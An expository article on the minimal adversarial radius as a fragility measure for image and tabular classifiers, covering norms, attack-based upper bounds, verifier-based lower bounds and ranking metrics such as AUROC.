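# The minimal adversarial radius as a measure of classifier fragility, compared with gradient-norm and attribution-based scores

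## Margins, norms and the smallest change that flips a decision

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" or "reject" for a loan application, or the name of an animal for a photograph. The minimal adversarial radius of an input is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier alter its decision. An input with a small radius lies close to the border between two classes, while no small change will flip the decision for an input with a large radius.

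Interest in the minimal adversarial radius began with security. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, trace the problem from spam filtering, where senders altered messages to escape the filter, to deep neural networks for images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, showed a photograph that a network classified as a whale and, after a slight change, as a turtle. For GoogLeNet, a well-known image network of the time, the norm of the changes they found averaged about 0.2% of the norm of the image.

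Computing the exact radius takes too long for large networks, so practitioners use substitutes. Some measure the distance to a change of class along one chosen direction. Others, such as the gradient norm, are not distances and are useful only to the extent that they correlate with the radius.

### Scores, margins and gradients

A classifier takes as input a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), one per feature. The features of a photograph are its pixel values, and those of a loan application might be income, age and existing debt. The classifier computes one score for each class from these numbers and picks the class with the highest score. In neural networks, the raw scores are usually called logits.

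The margin at an input is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score among the other classes. If the scores are 7, 4 and 1, the margin is 3. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero, so that at least two classes tie for the highest score.

Finding the distance from an input to the decision boundary requires knowing both the margin and how fast it falls as the input changes. The margin alone is not enough because it depends on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point out that multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves every decision unchanged. For example, multiplying the scores by ten turns a margin of 3 into 30 without moving the boundary.

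The gradient of the margin with respect to the input gives this rate as a list of d slopes, one per feature. A slope of −2 for income means that raising income by 0.1 lowers the margin by about 0.2. Multiplying the scores by ten multiplies both the slopes and the margin by ten, so their ratio does not change. Other quantities, such as the predicted probability and the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce), also have input gradients. These differ from the margin gradient, so "the gradient norm" is ambiguous unless one names the quantity.

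### Norms and dual norms

A norm measures the size of a change δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d) as a single number. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The l2 norm is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. For the change (0.3, −0.4), the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The l-infinity norm of a change never exceeds its l2 norm, which never exceeds its l1 norm.

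The choice of norm affects what the smallest change looks like. According to Hein and Andriushchenko, minimal l-infinity changes are small and touch all features, while minimal l1 changes are sparse and in the extreme case alter a single feature. Minimal l2 changes are more spread out than l1 changes but still localised. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a model robust to dense changes may be much weaker against sparse ones. No norm perfectly models what people notice, as Zhao (2026) says of l2 and l-infinity in *From Approximation to Emergence*, but each makes the permitted change explicit.

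Every norm for measuring changes has a dual norm for measuring slopes. If a score has slopes g = (g₁, …, g_d), a change δ moves the score by g·δ = g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d. The dual norm of g is the most that a change of size 1 can move the score.

If the score has gradient g = (3, 4), an l-infinity limit of 1 lets both features move by a full unit, which raises the score by at most 3 + 4 = 7, the l1 norm of g. Under an l1 limit of 1, the largest increase comes from moving only the second feature and is 4, the l-infinity norm of g. Under an l2 limit of 1, the largest increase comes from moving along g and is √(9 + 16) = 5, the l2 norm of g. So l1 and l-infinity are dual to each other, and l2 is its own dual. In general, l_p is dual to l_q when 1/p + 1/q = 1.

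Zhao uses this duality to explain why inputs with many features are easy to disturb. Suppose an input has 10,000 features, each with a slope of only 0.01. Moving one feature by 0.01 shifts the score by just 0.0001, but moving all of them by 0.01 in the harmful direction shifts it by 1. The l-infinity size of the change is 0.01 in both cases.

### The definition and the choices inside it

Let δ stand for a change to an input x. The minimal radius is

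r(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ such that x + δ is a valid input and its predicted class differs from that of x.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of δ in a stated norm. Zhao writes "infimum" instead of "smallest" because the classes only tie at the boundary, and the decision changes just beyond it. Hein and Andriushchenko count the tie as a flip. Both definitions give the same radius wherever the boundary separates two classes. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call this radius the input margin and list "minimum distortion" and "robust radius" as synonyms.

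Authors disagree about which class the flip should start from. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare the new prediction with the original one, as in the formula above. Croce and Hein compare it with the true class, as do Scionis and colleagues. The choice matters for inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. Such an input has a radius of zero if the flip starts from the true class, because it needs no change, but a positive radius if the flip starts from the predicted class. The true-class version suits Scionis and colleagues because they plot the share of inputs that stay correctly classified as the permitted change grows, and that curve should start at the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

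Another option is to compare the new prediction with the correct answer for the changed input. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) presents all these definitions together, and *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) defines a separate minimum distance for each. The definitions agree if the classifier is right about the original input and small changes to the input don't change the correct answer. Both conditions are plausible for clear photographs, but they can fail elsewhere.

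Diochnos and colleagues calculated how much the average distance to a changed prediction can differ from the average distance to an error. Their inputs are random bit strings, distance is the number of bits flipped, and the classifier answers "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the learned rule requires twenty bits and the true rule only two. Changing the learned rule's "no" to "yes" requires switching on every missing bit among the twenty, so by their formula the average distance to a changed prediction is about 10. Causing an error takes far fewer flips, because switching on the two bits of the true rule makes "yes" the correct answer while the learned rule still gives "no". Their bound on the average distance to an error is 3. They therefore prefer the error-based definition in general.

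The prediction-change version is more practical for scoring individual predictions because it doesn't require a label, and the new cases a classifier is used on have no labels. Unless stated otherwise, "minimal radius" means this version.

The smallest change also depends on whether the new label can be any other class or must be a specified one. A rejected loan applicant, for example, cares about changes that lead to approval. Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, search for a change that leads to a specified target label. The minimal radius allows any other class, so it equals the smallest of the distances to the individual classes.

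### The exact answer for a linear classifier

The minimal radius has a simple formula for a linear classifier. With two classes, the difference between their scores is f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The sign of f(x) gives the decision, |f(x)| is the margin, and the gradient of f is w at every input.

Take an input with f(x) > 0. A change δ turns f(x) into f(x) + w·δ, so reaching the boundary requires w·δ = −f(x). By the definition of the dual norm, a change of size ‖δ‖ can lower the score by at most ‖δ‖ times the dual norm of w. (This is Hölder's inequality.) Hence ‖δ‖ must be at least f(x) divided by the dual norm of w. Some change attains this limit, because the dual norm is by definition the best achievable movement per unit of size. If there are no limits on the input, therefore,

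r(x) = margin ÷ dual norm of w.

An appendix to *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves the same result as a lemma for all l_p norms with p ≥ 1.

With w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the input x = (3, 1) has a score and margin of 3·3 + 4·1 − 5 = 8.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of w | Minimal radius | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 5 | 8/5 = 1.6 | (2.04, −0.28) |
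| l-infinity | 7 | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 | (1.86, −0.14) |
| l1 | 4 | 8/4 = 2 | (3, −1) |

The same input has a different radius and nearest boundary point under each of the three norms. The smallest l2 change is parallel to the weight vector, the smallest l-infinity change lowers both features equally, and the smallest l1 change alters only the second feature.

With more than two classes, each rival k has its own boundary with the predicted class c. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the region of the predicted class as a polyhedron with these boundaries as its faces, and the radius is the distance to the nearest face:

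r(x) = the minimum over rivals k of (f_c(x) − f_k(x)) ÷ dual norm of (w_c − w_k).

The nearest face may not belong to the runner-up. Suppose the example, with predicted class A and rival B, gains a class C whose score is 6 below A's, with a weight difference of (0, 2). C is now the runner-up, and the margin is 6. Dividing that margin by the norm of its gradient gives 6/2 = 3, the l2 distance to the boundary with C. But the boundary with B is still 1.6 away, so 3 is nearly twice the true radius.

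A named target adds another complication, because the target has to outscore every other class, not only the one it replaces. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) considers this problem for a linear classifier whose inputs are concepts such as "has curved beak". It gives a quick formula that compares the target with only the original class, and a slower one that compares it with every class. The any-rival radius avoids the problem because the decision changes as soon as any class overtakes the original.

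For a neural network, we can estimate the minimal adversarial radius by dividing the margin at the input by the dual norm of the margin's gradient, which replaces the weights used in the linear case. This first-order estimate, called the normalised margin, is accurate only to the extent that the gradient stays roughly constant between the input and the decision boundary, and only if the runner-up class is the one with the nearest boundary.

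### Valid inputs

The formula assumes that every feature can take any value, but real inputs have limits. For example, pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, and a count cannot be negative. Ruling out changes that break these limits can only increase the radius or leave it the same.

All three boundary points in the table have a negative second feature, which is impossible if that feature is a count. In that case, the nearest valid boundary point in l2 is (5/3, 0), and the radius rises from 1.6 to about 1.67. The radius also rises from 1.14 to 1.33 in l-infinity and from 2 to 2.33 in l1.

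Clipping the unrestricted answer back into the valid range can leave the decision unchanged. In the example, clipping (2.04, −0.28) gives (2.04, 0), where the score is 1.12 and the decision has not flipped. Hein and Andriushchenko note that the main methods of the time handled limits by clipping, and they give an exact procedure for linear classifiers that takes little more computation than sorting the features.

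Sometimes no valid change can flip the decision. If the first feature is 3 and cannot be changed, as might be true of a date of birth, changing the count can lower the score only to 4. That is not low enough to flip the decision, so the radius is infinite by convention.

### Units and tabular data

The radius depends on the units of each feature, which matters for tabular data because columns, unlike pixels, generally do not share one scale. If the first feature of the same input is expressed in a unit ten times larger, its value falls from 3 to 0.3, and its weight in the same classifier rises from 3 to 30. The score is still 8 and every decision is the same, but the l2 norm of the weights is now about 30.27 and the radius falls from 1.6 to about 0.26. With a unit ten times smaller than the original, the weight is 0.3 and the radius is about 1.99.

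Changing the units of an input feature multiplies every radius by the same factor in a two-class linear model without input limits, so the order of the predictions stays the same, but in other models the order may change. Suppose the smallest change that flips one loan decision is 1,000 dollars of income, and the smallest that flips another is two years of age. If income is measured in thousands of dollars, the radii are 1 and 2, and the first decision looks more fragile. If it is measured in dollars, the radii are 1,000 and 2, and the second looks more fragile.

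A plain norm fits tabular data poorly for reasons beyond units. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (2020) lists several: categories mixed with real numbers, missing values, columns that an attacker cannot change, and rules about which combinations are possible. Categories such as "married" and "divorced", for example, have no natural distance between them. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) adds that l_p limits do not preserve the relations between columns, and shows a standard gradient attack producing records that visibly depart from the distribution of the Adult dataset, a widely used table of census records.

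*TabAttackBench* (2025) keeps the l1, l2 and l-infinity distances but adds measures of sparsity, sensitivity and deviation from the data. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) argues that the main constraint should be what a change costs the adversary, not how similar the original and altered records look.

Cost is a sensible unit for studying people who game the system, but it is less helpful for studying errors in the data. For those, Kuriabov and colleagues offer a better unit, the measurement resolution of a feature. If a label flips under a change smaller than the instrument can resolve, the decision is unstable to measurement noise. Dividing each column by its resolution, or by its typical error, gives the radius a meaning it lacks in arbitrary units. A tabular radius cannot be interpreted unless its scaling is published with it.

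### Scores as rankings

Often it is enough to know which predictions are most fragile, without knowing the radius of each. A bank that can recheck only a hundred decisions a day, for example, needs to know which hundred to pick. A ranking signal is a score used only to order predictions from most to least fragile. Its units do not matter, because multiplying every score by a thousand leaves the order unchanged.

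Judging a ranking signal requires a reference. Suppose the reference is the known l2 radii of four predictions, and the signal is the margin, which takes little compute. We treat a smaller margin as a sign of greater fragility.

| Prediction | Minimal radius | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 2 |
| B | 0.9 | 5 |
| C | 1.5 | 4 |
| D | 3.0 | 9 |

Rank correlation compares the two orderings as a whole. Kendall's version compares how the two columns order each pair. They agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on B and C, so the correlation is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Spearman's version uses the differences in rank and gives 0.8 here. Both range from −1 for reversed orders, through values near 0 for unrelated orders, to 1 for identical ones.

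AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires a yes-or-no label for each prediction. Suppose a prediction counts as fragile if an l2 change of size 1 or less can flip it. Then A and B are fragile, and C and D are stable. AUROC is the probability that the signal places a randomly chosen fragile prediction above a randomly chosen stable one, with ties counting half. The margin orders three of the four pairs correctly (A–C, A–D and B–D) and B–C wrongly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect signal 1.

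The AUROC depends on the threshold. At 0.5 only A is fragile, and at 2 only D is stable. In both cases the margin separates the groups perfectly and the AUROC is 1, although the two columns are unchanged. Ngnawé and colleagues prove that the margin separates fragile from stable inputs perfectly at every threshold if and only if it puts all inputs in the same order as the radius. A high AUROC at one threshold is weaker evidence that the orders match. They also point out that the radius is of little use for identifying vulnerable inputs in a model where every input is vulnerable. AUROC is then undefined, since there are no stable predictions to form pairs with.

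AUROC also reflects little of the harm a missed case can do. For settings where misses are serious, Ngnawé and colleagues report how many stable inputs the signal flags when its threshold is loose enough to catch 95% of the fragile ones. In the small example, catching both A and B requires flagging every input with a margin up to 5, which includes C as a false alarm.

### LIME and SHAP

Attributions are another candidate ranking signal, besides margins and gradients. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, measuring how much each contributed to a prediction. LIME and SHAP are two widely used attribution methods.

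LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) generates many altered copies of an input and records the classifier's output on each. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes the difference between a prediction and a baseline prediction, such as the average over a reference dataset, and divides it among the features. It does this using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. A feature's share is its average effect over all the orders in which the features can be added.

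Each list has one entry per feature, as a gradient does, so it can give a direction to search for a flip or be reduced to a single number for ranking predictions, though neither list measures the distance to the decision boundary.

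## How the minimal radius is bounded and estimated

A single division gives the minimal radius for a linear classifier, but no such formula exists for a deep network, so researchers compute upper and lower bounds instead. An attack searches for a small change that flips the decision, and the size of any such change it finds is an upper bound. A proof that no change up to a certain size can flip the decision gives a lower bound.

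### Why the exact radius is hard to compute

Many networks consist of linear layers separated by ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If we knew which ReLUs output zero at the nearest boundary point, we could treat the network as linear there, and the minimal radius would be easy to compute. But each ReLU can either pass on its input or output zero, so 100 ReLUs allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations. The nearest boundary point could belong to any combination that occurs near the input.

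*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verification algorithm of the same name, proves that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves any NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Approximating the minimal radius is also hard. Suppose an algorithm returns a lower bound and guarantees that the true radius is at most α times as large. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, for l1 changes to a network with n neurons, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an α much below ln n unless P = NP. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. Both results concern the worst case, so the radius may still be easy to compute or approximate for a particular network and input.

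### Upper bounds from attacks

A successful attack returns an adversarial example, a changed input that the classifier puts in a different class. The size of the change is an upper bound on the minimal radius, which may be much smaller. The attack may stop at the first change that flips the class, or settle in a local minimum, where no slight adjustment makes the change smaller although a smaller successful change exists elsewhere. Any error in the estimate is therefore an overestimate, which makes the prediction look more stable than it is.

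DeepFool, the 2015 attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, repeatedly applies the formula for linear classifiers. It replaces each class score with its linear approximation at the current point, computes the distance to the approximate boundary with each rival class, and steps to the nearest one. It repeats this from the new point until the decision changes. Because the steps can converge to a point exactly on the boundary, the method finally lengthens the total change by 2% to cross it.

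A small example shows how this can overshoot. The sign of f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − x₂ − x₁² separates two classes, and the input is (0.5, 0). The score there is 0.75 and the gradient is (−1, −1), with an l2 norm of about 1.41, so the linear approximation puts the boundary 0.75/1.41 ≈ 0.53 away. A step of that length leads to (0.875, 0.375), where the score is −0.14, which flips the decision and ends the search. But the nearest boundary point is roughly (0.885, 0.217), at a distance of 0.44, so the answer is 20% too large even before the extra 2%.

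Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their greedy method is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, but it was fast. On a laptop from 2015, it took 220 milliseconds per image for a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. An earlier optimisation method took more than seven seconds and found slightly larger changes.

The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), spends far more computation to find smaller changes. It looks for the δ that minimises

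‖δ‖ + c × (margin still to overcome),

where the second term drops to zero once the decision has flipped. The constant c sets the trade-off. If c is too small, the search stays near the original input and never flips the decision. If c is too large, the search rushes across the boundary by whatever route lowers the second term fastest, and the change ends up larger than necessary. The attack therefore tries a value of c, runs 10,000 steps of gradient descent, then lowers c if the decision flipped and raises it if not. Twenty rounds of this binary search home in on the smallest c that still works.

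The attack keeps pixels between 0 and 1 without clipping by writing each changed pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies in that range for every w, and searching over w. The choice of loss matters more, since the best of seven candidates gave changes about a third the size of those from the worst. The best-performing losses used logits. With a poorly chosen loss, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c could suit the whole path between them.

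Both attacks need gradients. HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, needs only the predicted label, so it also works on a model that someone can query but not inspect. It starts by mixing random noise into the input until the label changes, and then repeats three steps:

1. A binary search between the original input and the current adversarial example finds a point just across the boundary.
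2. The attack makes many tiny random changes at that point. Each random direction counts positively if the label stays flipped and negatively if it reverts. The average of these signed directions approximates the direction of the gradient.
3. The attack moves in that direction, halving the step until the label stays flipped. The next binary search then pulls the point back towards the original input.

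Chen and colleagues prove that an idealised version, with access to the true gradient, converges to a point where the line from the original input meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest boundary point has this property, but points further away can have it too.

Their results also show that the measured distance depends strongly on the number of queries. For a ResNet, a standard image network, on ImageNet photographs, the median l2 distance was 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. The search had still not converged at 25,000. Stopping at 1,000 queries would therefore have overestimated the median radius by a factor of more than eleven.

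### How far attacks overestimate the radius

Scionis and colleagues (2026) combined seven minimum-norm attacks on 30 image classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes. They added random restarts and runs aimed at particular classes, and for each image kept the smallest change that any run found. They then built ensembles that approach this pooled result with a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one query.

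An ensemble is scored by plotting correctly classified images against permitted change and comparing the area under its curve with the area under the pool's. A score of 100% means the two areas match. On 13 models not used to build the ensembles, raising the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries improved the average score from 97.8% to 98.9% for l1 changes, from 98.8% to 99.6% for l2 and from 99.3% to 99.6% for l-infinity.

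The score measures the excess in the distances relative to the gap between each image's distance and the largest distance in the pooled result, so a score of 99% does not mean that the distances are 1% too large. If the largest distance is 5 and the average is 1, a score of 99% corresponds to an average excess of 0.04, or 4% of the average distance.

A high average can also conceal large errors on individual images. On one CIFAR-10 model, 7.0% of the test images seemed to withstand any l1 change up to size 12 when the attack used 4,000 queries. With 12,000 queries, this share fell to 4.4%, so more than a third of the predictions that had seemed stable were not. The corresponding share for l-infinity changes on the same model fell only from 57.5% to 57.4%.

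*On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) assesses the accuracy of single attacks using average l2 distances on four image datasets. It compares each method with the smallest distance that any of three methods found for the same image. The three were DeepFool, a penalty search much like Carlini-Wagner, and DDN (Decoupling Direction and Norm), which searches inside a ball around the input, shrinking the ball if it finds a flip and expanding it if it doesn't.

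| Attack | Average passes through the network | Excess over the best-known distance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 2 to 3 per class | 22–30% |
| DDN | 1,000 | 10–19% |
| Penalty search | 30,000 to 51,000 | 2–5% |

These percentages, computed from the averages in the study by Brau and colleagues, understate the true excess because the best-known distance is itself an upper bound.

Measuring the true excess requires the exact radius, which can be computed only for very small networks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons that still recognised 97% of handwritten digits. They tested ten images with nine target labels each. For each of the 90 cases, they started from the distance found by the Carlini-Wagner attack and used the Reluplex verifier to check whether a flip to the target existed within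 a given smaller distance. They repeated this check in a binary search until they knew the minimal distance to within 0.001.

The verifier finished 38 of the 90 l-infinity cases. In those, the average distance was 0.042 for the attack and 0.038 for the true minimum. The minimum was on average about 12% smaller than the attack distance, but in many cases it was 30% or 40% smaller. The finished cases may also be easier than the rest, because the average attack distance over all 90 was 0.063, which suggests that the verifier tended to finish when a small perturbation was enough to change the label.

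When predictions are ranked by radius, the distribution of errors matters more than their average. If an attack overestimated every radius by 12%, the order would be unchanged. But Carlini and colleagues found that when the attack greatly overestimated the distance to one target label, it often did the same for other labels on that image. On one image of a 9, the true minimum was between 21% and 47% smaller than the distance the attack found, depending on the target. Taking the smallest distance over all target labels therefore does not remove these errors, and the image looks more stable than it is. Random restarts did not help much. Gradient descent found the true minimum when it started with a small step in the right direction, but an attacker does not know that direction in advance.

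Attacks can overestimate the minimal radius by more on models other than standard image networks. The bachelor thesis *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks* (Scholten, 2026) studied TabPFN, a pretrained network that classifies tables of data. On the Wisconsin Breast Cancer dataset, TabPFN looked much more robust than logistic regression and a support vector machine when Scholten attacked it directly with its own gradients. But adversarial examples made for those two simpler models flipped TabPFN's decisions at nearly the same rate. The distance to an example that transfers in this way is also a valid upper bound on the minimal radius, so for tabular models it is worth also testing changes found on a simple substitute model.

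### Lower bounds

Suppose the margin can change by at most L for each unit of distance. L is then called a Lipschitz constant of the margin. The margin has to fall to zero before the decision can change, so

r(x) ≥ margin ÷ L.

With a margin of 3 and an L of 10, for example, no change smaller than 0.3 can flip the decision. Ngnawé and colleagues state the equivalent inequality that the margin is at most L times the radius.

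This formula resembles the normalised margin, but the normalised margin divides by the dual norm of the gradient at the input only, while L must be at least as large as that norm everywhere in the region the bound covers. In the curved example, the l2 norm of the gradient is at most √5 ≈ 2.24 within a distance of 0.5 of the input. The lower bound is therefore 0.75/2.24 ≈ 0.34, and the true radius of 0.44 lies between this and DeepFool's 0.53.

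Using a single L for the whole input space is simpler, but the resulting bound is often very loose because one steep region weakens it even for inputs far away. Ranking inputs by this bound also gives the same order as ranking them by the margin alone.

Estimating L from samples is faster, but the resulting bound is no longer guaranteed. The CLEVER method evaluates the gradient at random points near the input and derives a bound from them. If the samples miss the steepest point, the estimated L can be too small and the "lower bound" can exceed the radius. Brau and colleagues ran CLEVER with 20 gradient evaluations per class, far below the recommended 512,000. Its bound exceeded the best-known distance for 32% to 67% of the images they tested close to the boundary, depending on the dataset.

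A formal verifier takes the network, the input and a distance, and tries to prove that no change within that distance alters the decision. Given enough time, a complete verifier such as Reluplex either finds a proof or returns a counterexample. Reluplex expresses the network as linear equations plus one constraint for each ReLU, lets some ReLU constraints fail temporarily, and repairs them as it searches for a solution. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs are not enough, so in many problems it avoids going through all 2ⁿ combinations of cases for n ReLUs.

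Incomplete verifiers replace the exact behaviour of each ReLU with a simpler range of possible values. Their proofs are valid, but a failure to find a proof does not show whether a flip exists. A binary search over distances with either kind of verifier gives a certified lower bound, the largest distance for which a proof succeeded.

These methods remain limited in the networks they can handle. In 2017, Carlini and colleagues put the limit of exact verification at a few hundred nodes. Reluplex's best-known success was on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which presents a framework for convolutional networks, still cites that result as the sign that the technique could work on real-world networks. Incomplete methods scale further. Brau and colleagues describe some that handle image networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, though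 these mostly suit l-infinity changes and ReLU networks. In July 2026, Scholten considered verification infeasible for large models and used attacks instead.

Randomised smoothing scales better because it treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent class. The larger that class's share of the results, the larger the input change that provably cannot alter the returned class. However, Brau and colleagues point out that this guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network may change its decision well within the certified distance, so that distance is not a lower bound on the original network's minimal radius.

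### A gradient estimate with a provable error

Close to the boundary, a much cheaper method comes with a guarantee in both directions. Brau and colleagues compute the gradient once at the input and follow it downhill in a straight line until the decision changes. Call the distance travelled t. It can't be smaller than the minimal radius r, since it leads to a boundary point. They prove that for any factor ρ between √2 and 2 there is a zone around the boundary, of some width σ, in which

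t/ρ < r ≤ t.

The proof uses two facts about smooth boundaries. When an input is near the boundary, the gradient there points almost directly at the nearest boundary point. A small enough piece of the boundary is also nearly flat, so it fits inside a thin slab. A line from the input in the direction of the gradient must therefore soon cross the slab, and with it the boundary.

The theorem applies to l2 changes with no limits on the input values. The score function must be infinitely differentiable, its gradient must not be zero anywhere on the decision boundary, and that boundary must not extend to infinity. Brau and colleagues concede that these conditions do not hold in general, since ReLU networks, for instance, are not differentiable everywhere. They argue that a smooth function can stand in for the network over the range of realistic inputs.

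They also show how the zone's width depends on curvature. For ρ ≈ 1.46, the guaranteed width is about 0.135 times the smallest gradient norm near the boundary, divided by the largest norm of the second derivatives there. In a linear classifier the second derivatives are zero, so the guaranteed width is unlimited. In the curved example it is only about 0.07. The method is still accurate at the input (0.5, 0), far outside that zone. The gradient line from that input crosses the boundary at a distance of 0.457, 3% more than the true radius of 0.442.

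An input inside the zone has a radius greater than t/ρ, and an input outside it has a radius of at least σ. The radius is therefore at least the smaller of t/ρ and σ, whether or not the input is known to be inside the zone. The bound's weakness is that nobody can compute σ for a real network.

Brau and colleagues therefore estimated σ from a random 60% of each test set, as the smallest best-known distance at which t was too large by more than a factor of ρ. With ρ ≈ 1.46, the estimated widths and average best-known distances were as follows.

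| Dataset | Estimated σ | Average distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.58 | 1.20 |

The zone covers only predictions closer to the boundary than average, though these matter most in a search for fragile predictions. The estimate becomes rough farther from the boundary. Across all the images in the comparison, t was on average 25% to 71% above the best-known distance, depending on the dataset.

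The article tests the lower bound with four attacks limited to changes no larger than t/ρ. Within the estimated zone, no attack succeeded on any MNIST or GTSRB image, but attacks did succeed on a few Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The article's text reports one such image for each of these two datasets, while a figure caption reports three and five. Even one success shows that using an estimated σ does not prove the lower bound.

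These results come from following a separate gradient line for each rival class and keeping the shortest distance. A faster variant follows only the line for the runner-up class. On the traffic signs, which have 43 classes, the faster variant raised the average distance from 1.67 to 2.22, because the runner-up's boundary was often not the nearest.

### When the bounds do not settle the order

If a verifier certifies that no change of size 0.3 or less flips prediction A, and an attack flips it with a change of size 0.9, then the minimal radius of A is between 0.3 and 0.9.

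| Prediction | Certified lower bound | Attack's upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.4 |

A and B must be more fragile than C, since their upper bounds lie below its lower bound. The bounds don't determine which of A and B is more fragile. If B's radius is 0.6, A is more fragile than B at a radius of 0.4 and less fragile at 0.8. B ranks as most fragile by attack distance and A by certified distance, while the midpoints of their bounds tie at 0.6.

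More computation may settle whether A or B is more fragile. A is more fragile if a longer attack flips it with a change of 0.45, whereas B is more fragile if a stronger verifier certifies A up to 0.75. Tightening the bounds for C is unnecessary because its place in the order is already certain.

The same intervals determine which predictions we can label fragile at a given size of change. At 0.6, A and B are undecided and C is stable. At 0.95, A and B are fragile and C is still stable. If we compute an AUROC from attack distances alone, we implicitly label every undecided prediction stable. It is more careful to compute the AUROC only on predictions whose labels are certain, or to report the lowest and highest values that the undecided labels allow.

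If two inputs lie within the zone where the guarantee holds, and one's gradient estimate t is more than ρ times the other's, the input with the larger t is certain to have the larger minimal radius. With ρ ≈ 1.46, estimates of 0.2 and 0.3 are far enough apart to determine the order, but estimates of 0.2 and 0.25 are not.

### Inputs with no flip found

When an attack with a size limit fails to flip a prediction, either no flip exists within the limit or the attack missed one. Only a verifier can determine which. Without a certificate, the radius could be anything above zero, so recording it as "greater than the limit" is unjustified.

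Weak attacks can fail erratically. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step along the signs of the loss gradient, failed to change the classification of some images even with a very large step. On one synthetic dataset, Scholten saw the success rate of a multi-step attack fall at some points as the permitted change grew, which should not happen with a perfect attack. These failures can mislead a binary search for the smallest successful change, because the search rules out all smaller changes after one failure.

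Leaving out inputs on which the attack fails biases the results, because the attack is most likely to fail on the stable ones. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports average distances for successful attacks only. For the hardest target labels, the average was 2.93 with a loss based on probabilities and 6.03 with the same loss based on logits. The first loss seems to find adversarial examples at about half the distance, but it succeeded on only 18% of the images, while the second succeeded on all of them.

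Replacing each missing value with the limit is also misleading, because the average then depends on where the researcher stopped. It is better to treat these values as "censored", as medical statistics does for patients who are still alive when a study ends. Each one is recorded as the limit, with a mark that no flip occurred before it. The median is still usable if the attack flips more than half of the inputs, and the share of predictions still unflipped can be plotted for each perturbation size up to the limit.

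In a ranking, all inputs without a flip should be tied at the stable end. Sorting them by another score, such as the margin, would build that score into the reference and favour it in any later comparison. Inputs that a verifier has certified up to the limit should have their own mark. So should inputs for which it has proved that no valid change of any size causes a flip, which are the only ones with an infinite radius.

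Removing the size limit often avoids the problem. HopSkipJump starts from an input that already has a different label, so it has an upper bound from the start. Ngnawé and colleagues ran the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack without a limit on all 10,000 test images. As a check, they took the share of images that were correctly classified and had a distance above 8/255, and compared it with the share that survived AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at that size. The two figures differed on average by 1.3 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 models and 0.48 for those trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. This agreement is reassuring about the totals, but both figures come from attacks and can miss the same flips.

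## The radius along a single direction

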